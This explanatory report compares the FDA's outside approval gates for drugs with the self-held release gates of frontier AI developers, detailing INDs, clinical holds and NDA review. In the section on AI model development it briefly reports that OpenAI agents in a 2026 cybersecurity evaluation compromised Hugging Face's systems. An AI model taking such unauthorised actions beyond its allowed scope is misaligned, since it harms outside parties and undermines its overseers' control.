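# Who Decides Whether to Proceed: Regulator-Held Gates for Drugs and Developer-Held Gates for Frontier AI

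## What is a gate, and who holds it?

A gate is a point in a product's development that the product may not pass until a person or body, the gate-holder, decides that it may. In the United States, a company with a new medicine faces an outside gate-holder, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when it wants to test the drug on people and again when it wants to sell it. A company with a new frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, is mostly its own gate-holder. It trains the model, tests it, uses it internally and releases it when its managers judge that they may, under rules the company wrote.

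CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that in 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing approach for AI similar to the FDA's, and that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted it. But section 3(c) of the executive order that President Trump signed that June authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats this as the order's most important clause.

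### Agency, sponsor, developer

The FDA is a federal agency within the Department of Health and Human Services. At both drug gates, it mainly judges evidence that others produce. According to *Step 3*, the agency's guide to clinical research, the team that reviews a proposed trial includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist, a chemist and a project manager who deals with the company.

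The sponsor is the party on the other side of the gate. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, which contains federal rules on human trials, defines a sponsor as whoever "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". A sponsor may be a drug company, a university, a government agency or an individual.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The boundary can be drawn partly by money. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only companies that have very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

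An outside veto is the power to stop a developer from proceeding, held by a body that the developer neither controls nor pays at will. Drug sponsors do pay user fees that help to support the FDA, as Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* mentions, but the fees are compulsory, and a sponsor that dislikes its reviewer cannot take the money to another. An auditor that a company hires is in a weaker position. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors may see a good deal and report it frankly, but the White House statement describes their task as to "monitor model safety" and does not empower them to hold a model back.

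### Six parts of a gate

Gates differ in more than who holds them, and six parts are enough to describe one:

1. The trigger: the event that brings the gate into play, such as a plan to give a new drug to people.
2. The evidence that the gate-holder requires before deciding.
3. Who produces that evidence, and who checks it.
4. The standard: how strong the evidence must be, or how small the risk, for the gate to open.
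5. The default rule: what happens if the gate-holder says nothing before the deadline. The product proceeds, or it waits.
6. Enforcement: who can make a refusal stick.

The FDA's two gates have opposite default rules for what happens if the agency does not act. A trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects, but a drug may not go on sale without an approval in force. The law tells the agency to act on an application to sell within 180 days, or a longer period agreed with the sponsor, but the sponsor still may not sell the drug if the agency misses the deadline.

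### The path of a drug

Drug development begins in the laboratory, where scientists search for or create compounds and then test the promising ones. Pew's *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) describes this testing as extensive laboratory and animal experiments. A drug intended only for such work is exempt from the rules on human trials. *Drug Development Overview*, a guide from the University of Florida's Biotility, says that at the end of this stage the researchers review their findings and decide whether the drug should be tested in people.

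If the sponsor decides to test a drug in people, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. An institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee, must also approve each trial before it enrols anyone.

Human trials then usually run in three phases, each exposing more people to the drug than the last. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to about 20 to 80 volunteers or patients to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it works against a particular disease and what short-term harm it commonly causes. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 people, lasts one to four years, and supplies most of the safety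 data.

By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. Together, these rates leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials. The FDA describes clinical holds as rare, so most drugs that drop out between phases probably do so because their sponsors give up on them, though a sponsor may give up because it expects the FDA to refuse the drug.

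After successful trials, the sponsor submits a new drug application (NDA), which requests permission to sell the drug and includes full reports of its studies. The FDA then approves or refuses the application. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from shipping a new drug in interstate commerce without approval, and its *Prohibited acts* section makes violations unlawful. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA can still withdraw approval if later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe. Friends of Cancer Research estimates that drugs take an average of 8.5 years to go from early laboratory discovery to approval.

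### The path of a frontier AI model

AI models move faster than drugs. According to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. This is the interval between two versions, so it is not directly comparable with a drug's 8.5 years. The stages also overlap, since a company may be training one version while its customers use another.

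Training comes first. The developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts it until its predictions improve. In a later step, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks and rewards success.

During internal testing, staff measure what the model can do, including how a criminal could use it, and try to break its safeguards. The developer may invite outsiders to help.

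Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release, for instance to write the company's software. It has no close counterpart in the drug path, and a capable model can do damage even when only its developer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no customer involved. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by the model itself as a risk of internal development as well as of release, so a gate placed only at release would come too late to address the risk during development.

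Limited release opens the model, or its most dangerous features, to chosen users. It does not have to lead to general release. In November 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general release but reserved Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

The developer sets the date of general release, when the model becomes available to the public through an app or an interface that other companies use to build products.

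OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows a developer deciding for itself when to pause, resume and release. After the Hugging Face incident, the company halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once it had put its own new safety requirements in place. Meanwhile, its testers found that Astra could turn previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser into a working attack on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the Preparedness Framework, the company's written safety rules, but that its safeguards were still good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most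 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company confined the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and chose the remedy. The gate closed for a time, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to reopen the gate.

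### One key and two

The table sets the FDA's two gates beside the gates that a frontier AI developer holds under its own rules.

| Part of the gate | New drug: FDA | Frontier AI model: developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First trial in people; sale | Points that the developer's own rules name, during development and before release |
| Evidence | Trial: animal data, manufacturing details, study plans. Sale: full reports of human trials | Tests of capabilities and safeguards that the developer selects |
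| Producer and checker | Sponsor produces, FDA checks | Developer produces and checks; outside testers by invitation |
| Standard | Trial: no unreasonable and significant risk to participants. Sale: shown safe, with substantial evidence that it works | The developer's own; at OpenAI, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Default rule | Trial proceeds after 30 days; sale waits | Model proceeds unless the developer stops itself |
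| Enforcement | FDA, by clinical hold or refusal, with the law behind it | The developer's management; government only through powers meant for other purposes |

Drug sponsors also hold gates. A sponsor must itself conclude that a trial is reasonably safe before filing an IND, may withdraw the IND at any time, and decides whether to end its trials or apply to sell the drug. A drug therefore proceeds only if both its sponsor and the FDA allow it, whereas a frontier AI model ordinarily needs only its developer's decision.

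The word "ordinarily" allows for June 2026, when the US government also controlled access to some models. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards the result as "de facto licensing", which is a partly fair description because officials did keep models from the public.

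Measured against the six parts, however, it was an unusual licence. Officials could enforce a refusal, but by mid-October the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered among the things outsiders did not know. Unlike a drug sponsor, an AI developer could not look up the trigger or the standard. Congress may yet supply both. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, though at the start of December it was only a proposal. State laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but do not change who decides whether to release a model.

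The companies themselves do not claim that their own approval is enough. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules, and each pointed to his company's recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of its safety standards, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Those pauses show that a developer can refuse to proceed with its own model. They leave open how decisions change when only the developer's approval is required, and whether an internal review, however able and frank, can replace approval from outside the company.

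## How does the FDA control human trials?

Part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, June 2026) sets out how the FDA controls human trials. Once trials are under way, the sponsor chooses when to move to larger ones or give up, but the FDA can stop them at any time.

### What an IND contains

An IND opens with a signed cover sheet that commits the sponsor to three things: it will not start before the IND takes effect, an IRB will approve each study and keep reviewing it, and the sponsor will follow the other rules. The sheet also names the people who will monitor the trials and evaluate safety reports. The main parts of the application follow:

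- A general plan for the coming year: the diseases to be studied, the kinds of trial, the likely number of patients and any severe risks that the animal work suggests.
- An investigator's brochure, which summarises the drug's known effects and risks for the doctors who will give it.
- A protocol for each study, covering who may enrol, how doctors will set the dose and how they will watch for harm.
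- Manufacturing details, including what the drug contains and whether it stays stable for the length of the trial.
- Results from animal and laboratory studies, with the names and qualifications of the people who judged from them that the trial was reasonably safe.
- Any earlier use in humans, including a list of countries that withdrew the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

A phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline if it details the safety checks, but phase 2 and 3 protocols must describe every aspect of the study. The FDA reviews the safety and rights of participants in every phase. In phases 2 and 3, it also reviews whether the science is good enough to support an application to sell the drug.

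Some critics objected to this division when the FDA rewrote the rules in 1987, arguing that nobody can judge the safety of a study without judging its design. The FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation early in a drug's development, and accepted that some poorly designed phase 1 studies might go ahead as a result. It expected such studies to be few and to pose little danger, since it would still have checked each one for safety.

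### The 30-day wait

Once the 30 days have passed, the sponsor does not need an approval letter to start the trial, though the FDA can let it begin sooner. No investigator may give the drug to anyone until the IND takes effect.

The deadline puts pressure on reviewers because the rule does not provide for an extension. A reviewer who is still undecided on day 29 must either let the trial start or hold it. PharmaCyte Biotech filed an IND for a pancreatic cancer trial on 2 September 2020 and announced a hold on 2 October, 30 days later (Landenberger, *Pharmacyte's IND in pancreatic cancer put on hold*, 2020). In the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), Marc Scheineson, a former FDA associate commissioner who now practises law, said that rounds of questions may begin on the 29th day and that some trials never come off hold. He also complained that the agency now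 demands something close to a small sales application before early tests. His account may fit some applications, but the hold rates below show that most first trials start on time.

Some trials cannot begin just because the FDA has not objected. Emergency research sometimes enrols patients who cannot give informed consent, for example because they are unconscious. The sponsor must file a separate IND for such a trial and may not begin until the FDA authorises it in writing.

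In the ordinary case, a first trial needs a yes from its IRB but only the absence of a no from the FDA.

### Clinical holds

The FDA may put a phase 1 trial on hold for any of five reasons. It may do so if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are not qualified, if the investigator brochure is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the IND lacks the information needed to assess the risks. It may also put a trial for a life-threatening disease on hold if the trial improperly excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm reproduction.

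The FDA can also put a phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". In 1987 companies argued that the FDA should not stop a safe trial over its scientific merits. The FDA answered that a study that could never support approval would expose people to risk for nothing, but it chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden of proof on itself.

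The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of the problems reviewers look for. A drug may contain impurities that could harm people, or impurities the sponsor has not identified well enough to know whether they are harmful. A trial may dose all its participants at once with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, instead of staggering the doses so doctors can see how the first patient responds.

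Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. A count of holds therefore leaves out cases where a sponsor changed its plan to avoid one. If the talks fail, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold, sometimes by telephone. The FDA must then send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days.

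A full hold stops all the trials under an IND, and a partial hold stops only some of the work. If a held trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is already running, the sponsor may not enrol new participants, and doctors should take current participants off the drug unless the FDA allows treatment to continue for their safety.

In 1987 companies asked the FDA to give 48 hours' notice of safety holds and to delay other holds until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both because it wanted a power that it could use quickly and informally. Its reviewers have little time to decide whether a trial should start, and a sponsor can greatly change a trial once it has begun. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019, claiming that the FDA had put two of its programmes on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January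 2020, according to the Pink Sheet.

To end a hold, the sponsor must send a complete written response to the problems the FDA identified, and the agency must answer within 30 days. Even if the agency misses this deadline, the trial stays stopped until the FDA tells the sponsor that the hold is over. In fiscal year 2024, the agency received 288 responses to holds and answered 25 of them late, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

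| Event | What the sponsor needs | If the FDA does not act |
|---|---|---|
| First trial under a new IND | 30 days without a hold, and IRB approval | The trial may start |
| Emergency research without consent | Written FDA authorisation, and IRB approval | The trial may not start |
| New trial under an IND already in effect | Submission of the protocol to the FDA, and IRB approval | The trial may start at once |
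| Response to a clinical hold | Notice from the FDA that work may resume | The trial stays stopped |

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. The sponsor normally starts with the officials who reviewed the drug, and can then ask to meet more senior staff or suggest that the agency consult outside experts. An ombudsman helps with procedural problems, such as late replies. The FDA tried a more formal appeals process in the 1980s but dropped it, partly because sponsors rarely used it successfully. Formal disputes are still uncommon. The FDA counted 16 responses to major disputes in fiscal year 2024, across all kinds of drug review.

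The agency can also terminate an IND, which ends every trial under it. The grounds include false statements, failure to report serious reactions and, in phases 2 and 3, convincing evidence that the drug does not work. The FDA usually proposes the termination first and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the sponsor does not reply in time, the IND ends. If the FDA rejects the reply, the sponsor can request a hearing. If people face an immediate and substantial danger, the head of the FDA's drug or biologics centre must terminate the IND at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

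### Moving from one phase to the next

The FDA does not approve a drug's passage from one phase to the next, though many people believe it does. An IND can cover several phases, and the phases may overlap. Once the IND is in effect, a sponsor can start a new trial after submitting the protocol to the FDA and obtaining IRB approval, in either order. There is no second 30-day wait, even if the new trial is the drug's first in phase 3.

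The same two steps apply to important changes in a trial that is already running, such as raising the dose, enrolling many more people or dropping a safety test. A sponsor may act first and notify the FDA and the IRB afterwards only when the change removes an immediate hazard to participants.

The end-of-phase-2 meeting probably helps to explain the confusion. Before committing to phase 3, a sponsor can ask to meet FDA staff to discuss whether it is safe to continue, how to design the next trials and what else an application to sell the drug will need. The FDA scheduled 297 end-of-phase meetings in fiscal year 2024. But under the rule, the meeting is not intended to delay the move to phase 3, and the agency's advice is not binding unless it also issues a hold.

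Sponsors still have good reason to take the advice. FDA staff record any agreement in the minutes, and unless there is a significant scientific development, the agency will presume that trials run according to the agreement are designed adequately to support approval. A sponsor that does not follow the advice may spend years on phase 3 only to learn that the FDA will not accept the results. It cannot recover its costs in the meantime by selling the drug commercially, and it needs written permission to charge trial participants for it. The sponsor decides whether to advance, but it does so knowing that the FDA will later decide whether the drug can be sold.

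During the trials, the FDA relies on the sponsor to report safety problems. If a participant dies or nearly dies from a reaction that the drug may have caused and that was unexpected given its known risks, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of learning of it. The sponsor has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected suspected reactions, as well as signs of significant risk from animal tests or other studies. It also sends these 15-day reports to all the doctors running trials of the drug.

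The sponsor decides whether an event meets the test. The test requires evidence that the drug caused the event, and one case may be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs. When an event is common among people with the disease, the sponsor may need to compare rates between treated and untreated groups to see a pattern. A sponsor that wrongly blames the disease could therefore delay a warning. The annual report is a partial check because it must list every participant who died and the cause of death. The FDA can also demand further data within 15 days, and it can terminate the IND if the sponsor fails to report serious reactions.

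### How often the FDA imposes holds

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs, about half from companies and half from researchers. It put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. These figures come from the agency's internal database and its letters to sponsors, and exclude holds on trials that had already started.

In the letters, reviewers objected to the trial plan or other clinical matters in 67 cases, to the quality of the product in 60 and to the animal safety data in 39. Some letters raised more than one problem. In 62 of the 67 clinical cases, the reviewers were not reacting to harm already seen in people. They were usually asking for missing safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving the drug. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section.

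Such faults are often fixable. Within a year, 64 of the 125 INDs had come off hold, after a median of 111 days. The other 61, about 4% of the year's applications, were still on hold or had been withdrawn.

The FDA has put cancer drugs on hold at a similar rate. Of 956 cancer products whose INDs it received between 2014 and 2017, it put 75 on hold, or about 8%, according to an agency analysis cited by Awesome Capital (2024). Two thirds of those holds came before phase 1 began.

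The rate has varied much more at the biologics centre, which reviews gene therapies among other products. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reported that the centre put 26% of INDs on hold in fiscal year 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% in 2024 up to the third quarter. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and better staff training. The rate fell by two thirds even though the regulation on holds had not changed since 2009. How often an outside regulator blocks a product evidently depends on how the regulator and the applicant deal with each other beforehand, as well as on the danger of the product.

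Cell and gene therapies still face a disproportionate number of holds compared with small-molecule (conventional chemical) drugs, according to an analysis of four years of holds described in CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024). Peter Marks, then director of the FDA's biologics centre, offered several explanations for the number of holds in the field: more trials, inexperienced sponsors, applications missing key information and his centre's workload.

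The drug centre imposed a total of 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, 121 of them partial, up from 198 in 2012, according to the Pink Sheet. Using agency records, the *Wall Street Journal* also found an increase, from an average of 557 holds a year to 664 in 2017–2021, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The *Journal*'s totals are much higher than the Pink Sheet's, so the two probably counted holds differently.

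Much of the increase reflects more research. Holds rose 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose 43%, according to the *Journal* figures that Awesome Capital reproduces. Holds per application therefore rose only about 16%.

### A hold from order to release

The FDA must keep INDs confidential, so most of what the public knows about individual holds comes from the companies. One well-documented example is the partial hold on lovo-cel, a gene therapy that bluebird bio developed for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

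The therapy had already raised safety concerns. Bluebird suspended two of its own trials after a suspected case of leukaemia, as *Precisely Targeted Nanoparticles for CRISPR-Cas9 Delivery in Clinical Applications* describes. In 2021 the FDA imposed a hold after doctors diagnosed a participant with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia.

In December 2021 the agency issued a second, partial hold. According to Clinical Leader (2024), a patient under 18 had developed persistent anaemia, though not severe enough to need transfusions, and the hold covered only that age group. While it lasted, bluebird could not start treating new patients of that age.

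The cause was an underlying genetic condition in the patient. The FDA lifted the hold in December 2022, a year after imposing it, with procedures in place to screen future participants for the condition. The agency has 30 days to answer a complete response, so most of that year was probably spent finding the cause and a remedy. By March 2024 the FDA had approved the therapy for sale.

A year-long hold is longer than usual. Companies publicly announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between January 2020 and December 2022, and the FDA lifted about 80% of them during the period studied, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was a death or other harm to a patient, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the protocol. These holds seem to take longer to resolve than the first-month holds of 2013, which usually resulted from gaps in the application. The comparison is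 rough because companies do not announce every hold.

### Who stops most drugs

Far more drugs drop out of testing than the FDA places on hold. According to Pharmacy Times' *Oncology Drugs Have Lower Approval Success Rates Than Other Conditions*, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, examined 9,985 phase transitions and regulatory decisions from 2006 to 2015 and found that 30.7% of programmes succeeded in phase 2, close to the FDA's figure of 33%. That evidence is now old, but both figures indicate that most drugs that reach phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, do not get past it.

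By contrast, only about 4% of the 2013 INDs were still on hold or withdrawn a year after the FDA held them. The populations differ, since many of those INDs came from academic researchers. Even so, the gap is too wide for initial holds to explain most failures, which strengthens the case that sponsors themselves decide to stop most trials.

*Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* examined 905 trials listed in the US public register as of February 2013 that had enrolled at least one person and ended early. It found that 68% had ended for reasons other than the data the trial produced. Slow recruitment was the most common reason, accounting for 39% of all the terminated trials. The study covered only trials that had posted results, and the register did not separate stops ordered by the FDA from the rest. In China, which has a different regulator, *Analysis of Suspension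 of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found 298 suspended trials among 9,542, and the sponsor had made the decision in every case.

Sponsors sometimes stop trials for safety reasons without waiting for an order. In 2026 Novartis paused eight trials of rap-cel, an experimental treatment made from engineered immune cells, after three patients died of a severe immune reaction. Bristol Myers Squibb then paused a rival programme as a precaution (Pinchbeck, 2026, *A CAR-T safety halt for Novartis*).

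The FDA can impose a hold on a trial that its sponsor has already paused. MacroGenics stopped enrolling patients in a phase 2 trial of its cancer drug lorigerlimab after four participants had serious safety events and one of them died, and it told the FDA. The agency responded with a partial hold, which let existing participants continue treatment, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. MacroGenics then needed the FDA's permission to resume enrolment, whereas OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026 on its own judgement.

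## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

Once a sponsor files an NDA, the FDA must decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and that it works, a harder question than the one it faced before the first trial.

### What the sponsor submits

The U.S. Code requires the sponsor to send the FDA the reports of its studies, a list of the drug's ingredients, a description of how it makes the drug, any samples the agency wants and the proposed labelling. The labelling is the official information for doctors and patients, including the diseases the drug treats and the doses to give. The sponsor must show that the drug is safe and effective for the uses in the labelling.

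Under the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA may refuse an application if the applicant leaves out a report of a study it sponsored, including one that went badly, and does not explain the omission. It may also refuse an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

The agency first takes up to 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. It may refuse the application if, for example, parts of it are not in English, or if the company does not state that its human studies followed the rules on ethics committees and informed consent. In most such cases the company can ask for an informal meeting and then insist that the FDA file the application "over protest", in which case the FDA reviews it as it stands.

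The filing check can lead to a dispute over the evidence. According to AJMC, the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's application for a seasonal mRNA flu vaccine because of "perceived safety and efficacy concerns", then agreed in February 2026 to review it. Vaccines go through a parallel licensing process with a similar check.

### The review

A team of specialists divides up the application. Doctors weigh the drug's benefits against its harms, statisticians examine the trial results, and toxicologists study the animal data. Clinical pharmacologists look at dosing and at how the drug interacts with other drugs. Chemists assess the drug's quality and manufacture.

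The sponsor submits data on individual trial participants as well as its own summaries, so the FDA's statisticians can repeat the main analyses and try others. They can then check whether the drug looks effective only because of choices that a summary may not show, such as how the sponsor counted patients who dropped out.

FDA inspectors also visit some of the trial sites to compare the doctors' records with the data in the application, and they may visit the factories. The agency can refuse to approve the drug if the company does not give inspectors adequate access to its facilities and records.

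Reviewers should tell the applicant promptly about faults that are easy to correct, especially in manufacturing. About 90 days in, the applicant for a new type of drug can meet the reviewers to learn how the review is going. Reviewers usually hold major scientific objections until the end because they and their managers must consider them in light of the whole application.

For difficult cases, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee usually discusses the evidence in public and votes on questions from the agency. The FDA does not have to follow its advice.

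The decision then passes up a hierarchy. A psychiatric drug, for example, goes to the Division of Psychiatry, which is part of the Office of Neuroscience within the drug centre (National Law Review, *Tell Me What You Want, What You Really, Really Want*). The office director normally signs the decision on a drug with a new active ingredient, and the division director signs most others. The person who signs may disagree with the reviewers.

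Above them are the centre director and the commissioner, who is a political appointee. In July 2026, DeGette complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that political appointees had been making decisions that belonged to scientists. The top post has changed hands several times this year. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner around the start of December, replacing Kyle Diamantas, who had held that role only since May (Tobacco Reporter, *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner*, 2026).

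### The burden of proof

The sponsor must prove its case. Among the grounds on which the FDA may refuse an application are these:

- The sponsor did not test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods.
- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
- There is too little information to tell whether it is safe.
- There is no substantial evidence that it works as the label claims.
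- The factory or its methods cannot ensure the drug's quality.
- The proposed labelling is false or misleading.

Several of these grounds concern missing evidence, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous or useless. The Supreme Court noted in a 1973 opinion (available on FindLaw) that the law directs the FDA to refuse approval when substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking, so the agency cannot waive the requirement just because a drug looks promising.

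The law defines substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people, by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its labelling claims. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) quotes that phrase from the statute.

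A study is well controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients better. Some recover on their own, some feel better because they expect to, and some doctors see the improvement they hope for. The eCFR rules recognise five kinds of comparison:

| Control | What researchers compare the drug with |
|---|---|
| Placebo | An inactive preparation that resembles the drug |
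| Dose comparison | At least one other dose of the same drug |
| No treatment | Patients who receive nothing, where researchers can measure the result objectively |
| Active treatment | A therapy already known to work |
| Historical | Past experience of the disease |

If a new drug performs about as well as an old one in a trial comparing them, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. The sponsor therefore has to explain why the result is evidence that the new drug works, for instance by citing earlier trials in which the old drug beat a placebo.

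The standard leaves room for judgement. The rules require the FDA to decide what kind of data each drug needs and how much. Because "safe" cannot mean free of side effects, reviewers may accept harms in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a treatment for hay fever.

### Deadlines that do not approve the drug

Drug companies have paid fees to help fund reviews since 1992, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. Under the present agreement, which runs until September 2027, the agency aims to decide 90% of standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of filing. For priority applications, which involve drugs that could greatly improve on existing treatment, the target is six months. The filing date is 60 days after the company submits its application, so a company waits about a year for a standard decision and eight months for a priority one. Both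 targets exceed the 180 days set by law, which lets the FDA and the company agree to a longer period.

If the FDA misses its review date for an NDA, the drug stays unapproved, because approval takes effect only when the agency issues an approval letter. A reviewer with doubts about an NDA is therefore under less pressure than one with doubts about a first human trial. The FDA still has reasons to avoid delays, since companies and patients complain about them and Congress reconsiders the fee programme every five years.

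### Refusal

If the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter must describe every specific deficiency the agency has found, but if the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may send it before carrying out inspections or reviewing the label. Where possible, the letter also recommends what the company could do to get approval. The agency used to send "approvable" and "not approvable" letters instead. In the Federal Register (2004), it proposed replacing both with complete response letters, as it had agreed to do in its fee negotiations with the industry.

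The company can then fix the problems and resubmit the application, withdraw it, or ask for a hearing. Resubmitting starts a new review cycle of two months for minor changes or six months for larger ones. A company that withdraws its application can submit it again later. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but it must grant any reasonable request for more time.

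A company that thinks the FDA got the science wrong can meet the reviewers to discuss the letter and then appeal to more senior officials, as it can with a clinical hold.

Requesting a hearing is a more formal route, and the FDA formally refuses a drug only if the company takes it. Within 60 days of the request, unless the two sides agree otherwise, the agency must either approve the drug or refuse it and offer a hearing on whether it has grounds for refusal. If the dispute is about effectiveness, FDA rules generally require the company to support its request with adequate and well-controlled studies, so a company without them has little to gain from asking for a hearing.

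Courts can overturn an FDA refusal, but that does not necessarily put the drug on sale. In 1975, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FDA's refusal of a drug called Cothyrobal and sent the case back to the agency for a hearing, where the company still had to persuade the FDA (*513 F.2d 1063*).

Criminal law makes the FDA's refusal binding. Anyone who ships an unapproved new drug across state lines can go to prison for up to a year for a first offence, even if they did not mean to break the law. The maximum rises to three years for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. Federal courts can also order a company to stop, and the government can seize the drugs. A pharmaceutical company relies on factories, wholesalers and pharmacies that cannot easily operate in secret, so ignoring a refusal is rarely practical.

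### How often the FDA refuses

The most detailed study of refusals is *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014), by Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA. It covers 302 first applications for drugs with new active ingredients from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them (50%) on the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the sponsors resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days, which brought the total to 222 (73.5%). The other 80 remained unapproved.

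The FDA rejects applications to sell drugs much more often than it puts first trials on hold. Half the applications failed at first, even though sponsors had already abandoned most of their drugs during trials and presumably believed in the ones they submitted. A sponsor's confidence after years of work was therefore a poor guide to whether its evidence would satisfy an outside reviewer. The 80 unapproved drugs were not necessarily all bad, since some sponsors may have lacked the money or the will for another trial.

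Many of the 151 initial failures involved basic questions of trial design. In 15.9% of them, the FDA was uncertain whether the sponsor had chosen the right dose. In 13.2%, the trial measured an outcome that did not adequately reflect a real benefit to patients, and in another 13.2% the drug performed poorly compared with standard treatment.

Sacks and colleagues also compared drugs that the FDA eventually approved with drugs it never approved. Safety problems were about equally common in both groups, at 52% and 54%. Effectiveness problems affected 39% of the drugs approved later and 76% of those never approved. Sponsors could often answer a safety concern with more data or a tighter label, but had more trouble when the drug did not seem to work.

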